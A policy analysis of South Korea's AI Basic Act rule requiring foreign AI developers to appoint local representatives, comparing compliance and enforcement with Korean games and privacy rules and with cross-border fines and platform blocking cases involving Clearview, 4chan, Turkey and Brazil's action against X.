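South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 36 requires a foreign AI company without an address or office in the country to appoint a representative if it meets any one of four conditions. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026), in *What Is the Role of a Domestic Agent?*, sets them out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
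- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year
- a fine for disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, to stop or correct a violation.

The representative can be a person or a company and does not have to be Korean, but must be able to deal with officials and users in Korean. The appointing company must report the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publish them online.

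The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the most advanced AI systems. It asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as medical devices, hiring and lending. It also supports the safety measures that high-impact systems need, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

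These tasks are lighter than those under the EU's Article 54, which requires the representative to verify that the developer has met all its obligations. They also depend on what the company makes. The duty to report safety results applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that crosses a revenue threshold but has neither such a system nor a high-impact one must still appoint a representative, who will have little to do beyond staying in touch with the ministry.

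If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the Act treats the violation as the company's own. This is the reverse of the EU's Digital Services Act, which can make a representative liable for the company's violations. The Korean rule stops a company from blaming a hired firm for a false document. But it doesn't give the ministry a second party to fine, so the ministry still has the problem of collecting money from a company abroad.

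The fine for failing to appoint a representative is very small. The Act allows up to 30 million won, but the government's implementing decree sets the fine at 20 million won (about $13,000), whether the violation is a company's first or third. Lee Su-kyung reads this as strict because a first offence gets no discount, but it looks lenient from the company's side because a repeat offence costs no more. For a company that only just meets the AI revenue threshold, the fine is 0.2% of a year's AI revenue. For one that only just meets the total revenue threshold, it is 0.002% of total revenue. The EU could fine that second company up to 3% of its turnover, or 30 billion won, 1,500 times as much.

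For now, companies do not face even this fine. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. A ministry official told Son that companies must still appoint representatives during the deferral.

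According to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Only Anthropic Has Reported a Domestic Agent*, only Anthropic had finished reporting a domestic agent by 7 August 2026, while Google was correcting its application and OpenAI and others had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to ask why they were taking so long. No newer tally seems to have appeared by early December. There is also no public total of the companies that Article 36 covers, so the designation rate cannot be calculated.

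Anthropic named its Korean subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and listed a legal executive at its headquarters as the person who represents it. The ministry can therefore write to a local company, but the person in charge works abroad. This may suit both sides, since someone at headquarters can find documents and get decisions made, but it adds little of the pressure that comes from having senior people within a state's reach.

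### Criticism of the thresholds

Some critics say the thresholds in Article 36 are too high, and others say they are too low. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that they spare all but the largest foreign companies. That is true of the total revenue and user thresholds, which resemble those in the privacy law, as Mondaq's *A closer look at Korea's foundational AI Act* points out. It is less true of the new AI revenue threshold. A company needs to meet only one condition, and many little-known AI start-ups meet this one by earning more than $6.6 million a year.

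*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls the revenue and user thresholds arbitrary. It proposes stricter oversight only for companies, foreign or Korean, that have high-impact systems. The games figures support part of this argument, since they show that size can be a poor predictor of who breaks the rules. But a domestic company already has an office where officials can find it, so requiring only foreign companies to appoint a representative is not obviously unfair.

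The think tank's alternative would also leave out some of the companies that matter most. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), CSET's translation of the Act, defines high-impact AI mostly by its uses, including energy supply, health care, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. A general-purpose chatbot does not obviously belong on that list. A frontier lab could therefore owe the ministry a safety report on one of the world's most capable models but have no representative to submit it.

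CCIA (2025), the trade association that had earlier criticised a Korean rule on online sellers, also criticised the threshold for those safety reports, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of risk. It noted that the threshold would mainly catch American developers and would miss DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model trained with much less computing power. Representatives will therefore have no safety results to submit for some capable foreign models, even if the developers have enough Korean users to need a representative.

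Only the fourth condition in Article 36 is based on a company's conduct, as Kim Jae-won wants the games law to be. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) says the ministry can fine a company for breaching the high-impact rules only after the company disobeys a corrective order. A small foreign developer would therefore have to break those rules, receive an order, ignore it and be fined before it had to appoint a representative. This condition will rarely apply while the ministry defers fines.

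### Why games companies complied and AI developers delayed

| Korean duty | Applies from | Who has complied | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games law | October 2025 | All 81 obliged companies | Regulator pursued the last company and inspected representatives; no sanctions |
| Privacy law, subsidiary rule | October 2025, with six months to switch | OpenAI, out of 16 companies told to switch; no published result for the rest in these reports | Regulator identified companies publicly and set a fixed deadline |
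| AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Anthropic; total number of obliged companies unknown | Ministry encourages filing; most fines and investigations deferred |
| E-commerce law | 21 January 2027 | Not yet in force | Regulator promises immediate investigations |

The small fine can't account for the differences in compliance, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same fine and only Anthropic filed. In games, 80 companies had complied by July, before any sanctions had been imposed and before parliament added the power to restrict their services, though they may have expected tougher rules. The small fine probably helps explain why AI developers felt free to wait. By the arithmetic at the start of this report, a company that cared only about money would not file during the grace period, because the expected fine is close to zero. Anthropic's filing and Google's application therefore suggest that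 companies also consider other things, such as good relations with the ministry or a policy of following local law.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in South Korea, so that does not distinguish them either. *Anthropic's Korean Subsidiary Begins Full Operations* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a Seoul office on 17 June 2026 and called the country one of its fastest-growing markets. OpenAI also has a Korean subsidiary, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with the same ministry on public-sector AI, data centres and training.

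The grace period fits the evidence better. OpenAI faced two of these duties in the same country in the same year. It met the privacy duty one day before a fixed deadline, but it had still not met the AI duty more than six months after that law took effect. At that point the ministry was deferring fines and had not said exactly when it would stop. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the AI duty. Officials had singled out OpenAI and Google when they announced the thresholds in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

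This comparison is imperfect because the procedures differ, and some of the delay may be ordinary paperwork. Under the privacy law, a company names its representative in its privacy policy, and the regulator checks later. Under the AI law, it must also file a form that the ministry reviews, and Google's experience shows that the first attempt may not be enough.

Companies could also reasonably be unsure what Article 36 requires. It applies to companies without an address or office in South Korea, and the International Trade Administration's guide describes it as most relevant to those with no local entity. A company with an office in Seoul could therefore reasonably have thought it was exempt. Yet a ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. The government's digital agency has commissioned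 a study to define who must appoint a representative, what the representative does and how the process works, which suggests these points are still unclear. The uncertainty extends beyond Article 36. *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that a lawyer at an event in November 2026 criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who bears which duties.

The official who spoke to Son said companies were hesitating because they were still working out what authority a representative should have, and that they worried more about the effect on their contracts and their position under international law than about the fine. This is plausible for a lab that sells through cloud resellers and business customers, because a statement to one government about how a model works could contradict what the lab has promised elsewhere. But the explanation is second-hand, and the ministry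 has reasons to present the companies as careful rather than defiant.

There is also some evidence that the duty itself is not a serious problem. In its ten pages of comments on the draft decree in 2025, the industry group CCIA objects to rules on labelling, impact assessments, risk disclosure and computing thresholds, and asks for enforcement to be delayed by six months to a year. It does not object to the requirement to appoint a representative, and it probably would have if it considered the duty dangerous.

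AI developers may also have seen little need for a formal contact because they already had informal ones. The large developers had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect, and people in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that this made filing seem less urgent. Games companies are more numerous and many are smaller, so they are less likely to have met regularly with officials. If this explanation is right, the ministry can ordinarily reach OpenAI or Google more easily than the low number of filings suggests. Informal contacts are less reliable in a dispute, because they can stop answering and the company can later deny that a message to a lobbyist counted as an official notice.

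Expected changes to the law probably explain the least. A bill from May 2026 would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint it first and to keep a named contact available at all times. Some people in the industry think companies are timing their filings around the bill. Waiting would make sense for a developer that wants to appoint a law firm, since the bill might soon force it to switch. A developer willing to name its subsidiary, as Anthropic did, gains almost nothing by waiting, because that appointment would satisfy both the current rule and the proposed one. It is also unclear whether parliament gives the bill priority. Lawmakers introduced nine other bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, and none of those described in *About Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) concerns representatives.

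The most likely explanation is that AI developers had no firm filing deadline, and that unclear rules and existing contacts made it easy to delay. The games regulator also did more to secure compliance. It knew which 81 companies the law covered, pursued the last one and visited the representatives, while the AI ministry was still planning a meeting to ask companies about the delay. This remains an inference from a handful of cases, since there are so few AI developers and the industries are so different. The games law had also been in force for about nine months when it reached 99%, against six and a half months for the AI law in August, so the extra time explains a little of the gap.

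Even a complete set of filings would not show what companies do after they file. For example, another Korean rule required OpenAI to publish a report on its information security for the first time in 2026. OpenAI published the report but left out key figures such as how much it spends on security and how many people work on it, according to Bizhankook's *OpenAI's First Information Security Disclosure*.

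### The e-commerce duty in January 2027

South Korea will soon provide a better test of these explanations. From 21 January 2027, its e-commerce law will require large foreign online sellers and platforms to appoint a representative for consumer disputes and official notices. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that the country's Fair Trade Commission expects the duty to cover Apple, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

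A company will need a representative if it had worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or an average of at least one million Korean users a month at the end of that year. The user threshold is much easier to reach than the AI law's one million a day. Smaller companies will also need a representative if they have broken the law, been ordered to hand over reports or data, and caused serious harm to consumers or seem likely to. This condition applies earlier than the AI law's, which requires a company to have been fined for disobeying an order.

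The enforcement plan is also firmer. It includes a three-month grace period to help companies adjust, but this does not postpone the deadline, and an official has promised to immediately investigate companies that miss it. The commission explained the rules to OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu in person on 28 October.

OpenAI will then face two similar duties that are enforced differently. If it appoints an e-commerce representative by 21 January while its AI filing is still incomplete, that would be good evidence that deadlines and follow-up matter more than the company's general attitude to Korean law. If it delays both, unclear authority and worries about contracts would seem like better explanations. The AI ministry's grace period could also end as early as January, and a rush of filings then would suggest that companies had been waiting until they could be fined, even if only 20 million won.

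## Collecting fines from companies with nothing in the country

South Korea's fine for failing to report an AI representative is too small to worry a large company. A bigger fine would help only if the regulator could collect it, which is hardest when the company has no office or money in the country. Regulators in the EU and the UK have fined several such companies since 2020 and collected very little.

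### The fine on Locatefamily.com

The website Locatefamily.com publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), people struggled to get their details removed because the site had no representative in the EU. The law firm Hunton reports that the authority had received many complaints and found that the site had not complied with requests to erase data.

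In December 2020 the authority fined the site €525,000 for having no representative. It also ordered the site to appoint one or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2021) reports. The deadline was 18 March 2021, so the penalty would have reached its limit after 12 weeks, in June, and the site would have owed nothing more for continuing to ignore the order.

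The authority may not have known whom it was fining. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the company as "thought to be based in Canada", while a later study for the European Data Protection Board treated it as American and suggested that nobody had established its identity. The contract for that study, signed in November 2023, called for an analysis of the Dutch authority's legal options for collecting the fine, so the authority had evidently not collected it almost three years after the decision. There seems to be no report of a later payment.

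The same authority had more success with WhatsApp. In 2014 it took similar action against the company under an older Dutch law, and WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final. The threatened fine may not have been the reason, since WhatsApp had millions of European users and therefore much more to gain from an office there than Locatefamily did.

### The rule against enforcing foreign penalties

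The Board has commissioned two studies of this problem. The first, from 2021, looked at uncooperative companies in California, the UK and China. The second, Kastlová's *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024), examines how a European regulator might collect a fine in the United States from a company with no establishment, representative or assets in the EU. Kastlová uses Locatefamily as her test case and concludes that such fines are effectively unenforceable in the United States.

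Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another country's penalties unless a treaty or statute requires it. This is partly because they do not want to advance a foreign government's interests, and partly because judging whether its public laws were acceptable might cause offence. A leading English textbook states the same rule for English courts, so a company in London could rely on it too. In the United States, 38 states have adopted one of two model laws on foreign money judgments, both of which exclude fines. Courts in the remaining states generally reach the same result through case law.

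Under a Supreme Court test from 1892, American courts treat a judgment as penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to compensate someone who suffered harm. This applies whether the foreign law is civil or criminal. The Dutch fine would still be a penalty even if a European court confirmed it, because its purpose is to punish the company.

A dispute over Nazi memorabilia is the best indication of how a modern American court would rule. A French court had ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of these items and threatened it with daily penalties. Yahoo asked the American courts to declare the orders unenforceable. In 2006 a federal appeals court remarked that an American court was "exceedingly unlikely" to enforce such a penalty. The French court had never imposed one, so this was not a ruling on a real fine. Still, Kastlová knows of no case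 in which an American court has enforced a foreign penalty out of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' official acts.

She also corrects the 2021 study, which suggested that the American "act of state" doctrine might help European regulators. The doctrine stops American courts from questioning what a foreign government does on its own territory, but it does not require them to help that government collect money in California.

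Kastlová considers several ways around the rule, including having a regulator claim its costs instead of a fine. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000 in investigative costs against a man whom a securities regulator had found guilty of fraud. He had been able to appeal, and the money was not a punishment. But investigative costs do not rise with a company's revenue or with the harm it does, so they would rarely deter a large AI developer.

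People whose data the site published could also sue in Europe for compensation. American courts generally favour enforcing foreign judgments of this kind, but they would first ask whether the European court had proper jurisdiction over the company. Kastlová doubts that gathering public information about Europeans online would create a strong enough link for jurisdiction.

The Dutch authority could also ask the Federal Trade Commission, the main American privacy enforcer, to act. Their memorandum of understanding is not binding and covers only conduct that both countries prohibit. American privacy laws do not require companies to appoint an EU representative, so this option would not help against Locatefamily. It might work against a company that also broke American law, for example in how it handled children's data.

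### Clearview AI's fines

Clearview AI poses the same problem on a much larger scale. The American company copies photos of faces from the internet without permission and sells access to its database to clients such as police forces. Five European regulators have fined it.

| Country | Year | Fine | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| UK | 2022 | £7.5 million | Unpaid, with the case still in the tribunals |
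| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued | Unpaid |

The EU fines come to €95.7 million without the additional Dutch penalties, and the UK fine takes the total above €100 million. The French regulator imposed its second penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an order to stop collecting people's data and delete what it had. Fortune (2024) incorrectly attributes this penalty to Clearview's failure to pay the first.

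Clearview did not contest most of the decisions and appealed only in the UK, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. It also kept collecting photos, advertising more than 50 billion images when the Dutch fine came out in September 2024 and more than 60 billion by October 2025, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. These are the company's own figures, but there is no sign in them that the Dutch fine, its largest, slowed it down.

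Ignoring a foreign regulator can make legal sense. Kastlová notes that a company that takes part in foreign proceedings without disputing jurisdiction may lose the right to dispute it later in an American court. Clearview's UK appeal was about jurisdiction, so it did not run that risk. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that UK data protection law did not cover a service that Clearview sold only to foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. The case was then due to return to the lower tribunal, and Clearview could still seek permission to appeal, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Even if the UK regulator eventually wins, American courts are unlikely to enforce the penalty.

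European authorities and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. Feiner reports in *Dutch regulator slaps Clearview AI with $33 million fine* that when the Dutch authority announced its fine, it was also considering whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. No director seems to have been sanctioned by October 2025.

That month noyb, a digital rights group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The complaint relies on Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some data protection violations a crime, according to the news site PPC Land. A criminal case would give the authorities better access to evidence abroad, because the United States has binding agreements with EU countries on legal assistance in criminal matters. Kastlová explains that data protection regulators can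 use these agreements only if a violation amounts to a crime. But at the end of October 2025 it was not clear whether prosecutors would act on the complaint.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act is a useful comparison because it does not rely on local representatives. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act's best-known opponent is 4chan, an American discussion board with no presence in Britain.

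Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records two rounds of fines against 4chan. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content on the site. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring this and a second request, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines of £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for having no proper risk assessment, and £20,000 for omissions in the site's terms of service. Further daily penalties could have added about £48,000 by June, bringing the total to roughly £594,000.

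4chan had not paid its earlier fines and signalled it would not comply, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded to the March decision by posting an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster.

4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, had also sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is generally immune from lawsuits in the United States. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the forums' right to free speech or whether it could collect its fines in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

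The judge did comment on what might happen if Ofcom tried. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne considers the case over in practice. He has an interest in that view, and the judge's remarks do not bind other courts. But they fit the rule that Kastlová describes, so Byrne is probably right, at least about whether Ofcom can collect the fine. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover a fine.

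Like 4chan, most of the providers Ofcom has fined have not paid. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, gives the totals up to 6 October 2026. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, or about 2% of the total. In the first section's invented example, a state could collect 10% of a €15 million fine. If it could collect only 2%, the threat from that fine would fall from €0.75 million to €0.15 million.

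The 2% figure will probably rise, because some of the fines are recent and Ofcom has started trying to recover the overdue ones. Ofcom also began with small, risky services, most of them abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. They typically have British assets, which bailiffs can seize once a UK court has confirmed the debt. When a company has no such assets, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private investigators to find people and property it can pursue.

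Yet several companies that did not pay still changed what they did. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of Dawes's evidence which says that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. The four that blocked British users did not adopt the safety measures the Act requires, but British children can no longer easily reach their sites.

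One pornography provider complied more fully. In September 2026 it introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000, mostly for not having had them (Ofcom, 2026). By early October Ofcom had collected only £135,000 in total, so the company met the Act's main demand before it had paid the fine in full, and perhaps before payment was due.

These companies may have feared a court order against their business more than the fine. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers withdraw their services from a site, or make internet providers block it, but only while the site is breaking its duties under the Act. A site that adds age checks or stops serving UK users can therefore avoid such an order without paying its fine. Griffiths suggests that Parliament let Ofcom seek an order over an unpaid fine alone.

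### Pressure that does not depend on payment

A regulator that cannot collect a fine from a foreign company may still be able to fine its customers. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it to expect "hefty fines", according to Fortune. Sweden's privacy regulator had already fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. Organisations with offices and budgets in Europe cannot ignore such fines, so they have a reason to check a foreign supplier before buying from it.

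A buyer making such a check would easily spot a missing representative, but evidence on how many buyers look is hard to find. The pressure should be stronger on an AI lab that sells to European banks and hospitals than on Clearview, which told the Dutch authority that it served only agencies outside the EU.

Directors may also face personal risks. Extradition from the United States for a data protection offence seems unlikely, but a director under criminal investigation in Austria might hesitate to attend a conference in Vienna or change planes in Frankfurt. A director who loses a civil case in the Netherlands could also lose any property there. These risks would matter most to executives who often raise money, hire people or meet customers in Europe. They are still mostly hypothetical, since little had come of the Dutch inquiry or the Austrian complaint by October 2025.

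Fines can also damage a company's reputation, so a company that wants to look respectable may obey after a public fine. Kastlová cites Svantesson and the legal scholar Christopher Kuner, who accept that even an unenforceable rule may influence companies for this reason. But she also warns that unenforceable rules can discredit the law. When a company like Clearview ignores a fine, it learns that it can ignore later ones too.

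If Byrne's figures are roughly right, few American platforms openly defy Ofcom's orders, even though Ofcom has little prospect of collecting fines in the United States. He says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has a reason to stress how many platforms Ofcom has targeted, because he is campaigning for an American law against such orders. The platforms that did not refuse may not have fully complied.

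### What a representative would have changed

If Locatefamily had appointed a representative, the Dutch authority would have had no grounds for this fine. It could have fined the site for failing to erase people's data instead, but under the GDPR the representative would not have had to pay, and the money would have been just as hard to collect abroad. People would at least have had someone in the EU to contact, and the authority could have asked the representative to identify the site's operator.

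Easier notice would have helped even less against Clearview and 4chan. Clearview fought its case through the British tribunals, and 4chan's lawyer responds to Ofcom in public, so both know what regulators want from them. Notice is a bigger problem with some other services Ofcom pursues. Griffiths reports that some have incorporated in places where company registers contain little information, and that collecting a fine can depend on finding a person to serve with court papers. A representative would solve that problem, but a company that hides its owners is unlikely to appoint one.

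Making the representative liable, as the Digital Services Act does, would not have helped much either. The representation firm described in the first section, with €1 million in assets, could cover only about 3% of the Dutch fine on Clearview.

A state could collect fines more directly by requiring a foreign company to deposit money in a local account before serving residents, then taking any fine from that account. A written promise to pay future fines would be less secure. Kastlová notes that American courts do not treat a foreign state's claim under a contract or loan guarantee as penal, but a court might see this promise as a fine in disguise. The state would also need a way to enforce the deposit requirement, such as a power to block the service, because a company like Clearview would not pay the deposit otherwise.

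Representatives could be more useful to people seeking compensation. Before an American court enforces a European judgment, it can ask whether the company received proper notice and had a real connection with the country where the case took place. A company that has appointed a local firm to deal with people in that country would find it harder to deny either. Since the rule against enforcing foreign penalties does not cover compensation, someone harmed by a foreign company might collect in the United States even where a regulator cannot.

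## Blocking, throttling and advertising bans against online platforms

A state that cannot collect a fine abroad can still cut a company off from its local users or income. Turkey, Brazil, Indonesia and Nepal have all used or threatened such restrictions against platforms that had not appointed a local representative or registered with the government. Most of the large platforms in these disputes gave way within weeks or months. Rumble, a smaller American video platform, did not, and Nepal's government fell five days after it blocked 26 platforms.

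### How a state restricts a service

Access orders usually go to internet providers, because they have offices, cables and licences inside the country. When a customer types in a site's name, the provider can refuse to look up the site's numerical address, but customers can avoid this by using a different lookup service. Dropping all traffic to the site's addresses works better, but if the site moves to a network where it shares addresses with many others, blocking those addresses would block unrelated services too. Customers can also get around both kinds of block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country.

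Providers can instead throttle a service, slowing its traffic until the service becomes hard to use. The service stays nominally available, so a government can deny banning it. App stores can delist an app, which stops new downloads and updates but leaves the copies already on people's phones.

Other orders target a company's income. A state can forbid local businesses from advertising on a platform, or order payment firms not to transfer money to it. Users notice little, so a government probably loses less support than it would by blocking the platform. But these orders have little effect on a service that earns nothing in the country.

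All these orders depend on local companies carrying them out. According to a guide from the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, Brazil's electoral court, a blocking order works only if it has a sound legal basis, is technically feasible and gives clear instructions.

### Turkey's five steps

Turkey's social media law, in force since 1 October 2020, imposes these restrictions as escalating penalties. It requires foreign platforms with more than a million daily users in Turkey to appoint a representative to handle court orders and complaints about content. According to *Turkey adopts strict new regulations for foreign social media platforms*, by the law firm CMS, platforms must also report to the regulator every six months, and each failure to obey a removal or blocking decision can cost 1 million lira (about €115,000).

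The Turkish government wanted a way to remove individual posts. It had previously blocked whole sites, and critics saw the new law as a tool to stifle dissent, according to BusinessLIVE's *Turkey bans ads on Twitter under new social media law* (2021). Global Voices' *Turkey reins in social media* (2021) reports that an April 2020 draft started with throttling, cutting a platform's bandwidth by 50% and then 95%. The final law put two fines and an advertising ban before throttling.

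| Step | Penalty | Date | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine of 10 million lira | 4 November 2020 | Only VK, a Russian network, had appointed a representative by the deadline |
| 2 | Fine of 30 million lira | December 2020 | YouTube agreed on 16 December |
| 3 | Advertising ban | 19 January 2021 | Facebook agreed on 18 January, Twitter on 19 March |
| 4 | Bandwidth cut by 50% | Possible from April 2021 | Not needed against these three |
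| 5 | Bandwidth cut by 90% | Possible from May 2021 | Not needed against these three |

Facebook had at first told the government that it would not comply, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. The two fines did not change its mind. They totaled about $5.4 million for each company, but TRT World, the Turkish state broadcaster, reports that a company could have 75% of this waived by appointing a representative. That would leave about $1.4 million. The waiver stayed at 75% however long a company waited, so it gave companies a reason to comply eventually but no reason to do so quickly.

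The advertising ban gave platforms a deadline for appointing a local representative. Norton Rose Fulbright's *ICTA announces advertisement ban on Pinterest, Twitter and Periscope* (2021) explains that a banned platform could not sign new advertising contracts or receive payment for advertisements. The regulator could enforce this by punishing the Turkish advertisers, without having to reach a company in California. Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper, reports that Facebook escaped the ban by announcing the day before that it would appoint a representative.

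Twitter held out for 59 days under the advertising ban and agreed to appoint a local representative a month before throttling could begin. One plausible reason is that Twitter earned much less from Turkish advertising than Facebook did, so only the loss of its users was a serious threat. YouTube's timing is harder to interpret because it agreed soon after the second fine, but already knew from the published timetable that an advertising ban would come next.

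After platforms appointed representatives, Turkey's parliament tightened the law in October 2022. A representative who is an individual must now be a Turkish citizen living in Turkey. A platform with more than 10 million daily users must give its representative full legal, technical and financial responsibility, and if that representative is a company, the platform itself must have set it up in Turkey. Parliament also extended advertising bans and throttling to platforms that have a representative but disobey removal orders.

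There is some evidence that Twitter removed a lot of content at Turkey's request after this. Twitter reported receiving 971 requests from governments and courts worldwide in the six months after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, including 491 from Turkey, more than from any other country. It said it fully complied with 808 of the 971. Before the May 2023 election, Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey, and Musk said the alternative was to have the whole service throttled. He did not mention the representative in explaining the decision.

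These figures do not isolate the effect of the 2020 law. Turkey was already among the countries that sent Twitter the most removal demands, and Twitter's change of owner may explain much of the higher compliance. Turkey also kept restricting access to entire platforms that had agreed to appoint representatives. Internet providers slowed Twitter for several hours after the February 2023 earthquakes, and the government blocked Instagram for more than a week in August 2024.

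### The block on X in Brazil

Brazil's dispute with X (formerly Twitter) began with orders to block accounts. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, was investigating supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro over disinformation and threats against officials. These supporters included Allan dos Santos, a Brazilian blogger who lives in the United States.

X had an office in São Paulo, a representative and a subsidiary with registered capital of R$509 million when it started to disobey Moraes's orders. On 13 August 2024 Moraes fined it for not blocking dos Santos's account. On 17 August X announced that it was closing the office, saying the court had threatened to hold its representative personally responsible. The next day Moraes froze X's bank accounts, vehicles and property in Brazil and barred payment firms from paying it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Attack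 on Free Speech Abroad* (2026). Republican congressional staff wrote the report, and they regard his orders as censorship.

A company can have less cash than its registered capital, and Moraes also looked beyond X for money. He froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and made it jointly liable for X's fines, reasoning that Musk controlled both companies and ran them for common purposes. Starlink appealed, arguing that it had nothing to do with the case, but another justice refused to release the money.

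Moraes then gave Musk and his companies 24 hours to name a new representative, and nobody replied. On 30 August he suspended X until it obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative. In that order, Moraes (2024) called the fines, Starlink's liability and the demands for a representative totally useless, because X was still disobeying.

He ordered the telecoms regulator, Anatel, to carry out the suspension and report back within 24 hours. He also told Apple and Google to delist X and popular VPN apps, and told internet providers, phone companies and the operators of Brazil's main data links to obstruct the X app. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X faced a fine of R$50,000 (about $8,900) a day. Later that day he paused his instructions to the app stores and network companies to spare them disruption in case X complied. Anatel still had to carry out the suspension, and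 a panel of justices upheld both the suspension and the VPN fines.

Starlink was one of the internet providers that had to block X. Fortune (2024) reported on 2 September that Starlink had informally told Anatel it would not do so, but it changed its mind the next day. Starlink needed a Brazilian licence and had about 150,000 subscribers in Brazil in early 2024, so it had its own business there to lose.

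On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to transfer R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) from the frozen X and Starlink accounts to the treasury, then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Because the money was already in Brazilian banks, Brazil had collected more within a month of freezing the accounts than Ofcom has from all the foreign and British services it has fined under the Online Safety Act.

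Yet losing the money did not make X comply. A week later X became available again to many Brazilians after an update sent its traffic through another company's network, and the court added a new daily fine. X gave way only after this fine. By 21 September it had named a lawyer as its representative and started to suspend the accounts, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) reports nine blocked accounts.

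Moraes kept the block in place until X paid what it owed, which by early October was about R$28 million ($5.2 million). X first sent the money to the wrong bank account, and Moraes restored the service on 8 October, after 39 days. Many users had moved to rivals such as Bluesky and Threads during the block, according to CNN (2024).

The conflict continued under the new representative. In February 2025 Moraes fined X R$8.1 million for withholding registration data on an account attributed to dos Santos. According to Newsday, X said it had blocked the account but did not collect the data Moraes wanted, and argued that the user had no technical connection with Brazil. X was now willing to block the account, which it had refused to do in August 2024, but it was still resisting the order for user data. Moraes also threatened X's representative with prosecution, according to heise online's *Brazilian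 court sentences X to a fine*.

### Telegram and Rumble

Brazil had already used the same threat against Telegram, a messaging service then based in Dubai. In March 2022 Moraes ordered Telegram suspended because it had ignored orders to block accounts, including some run by dos Santos, and had no representative in the country. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, apologised and blamed the lapse on the court's emails going to an old address.

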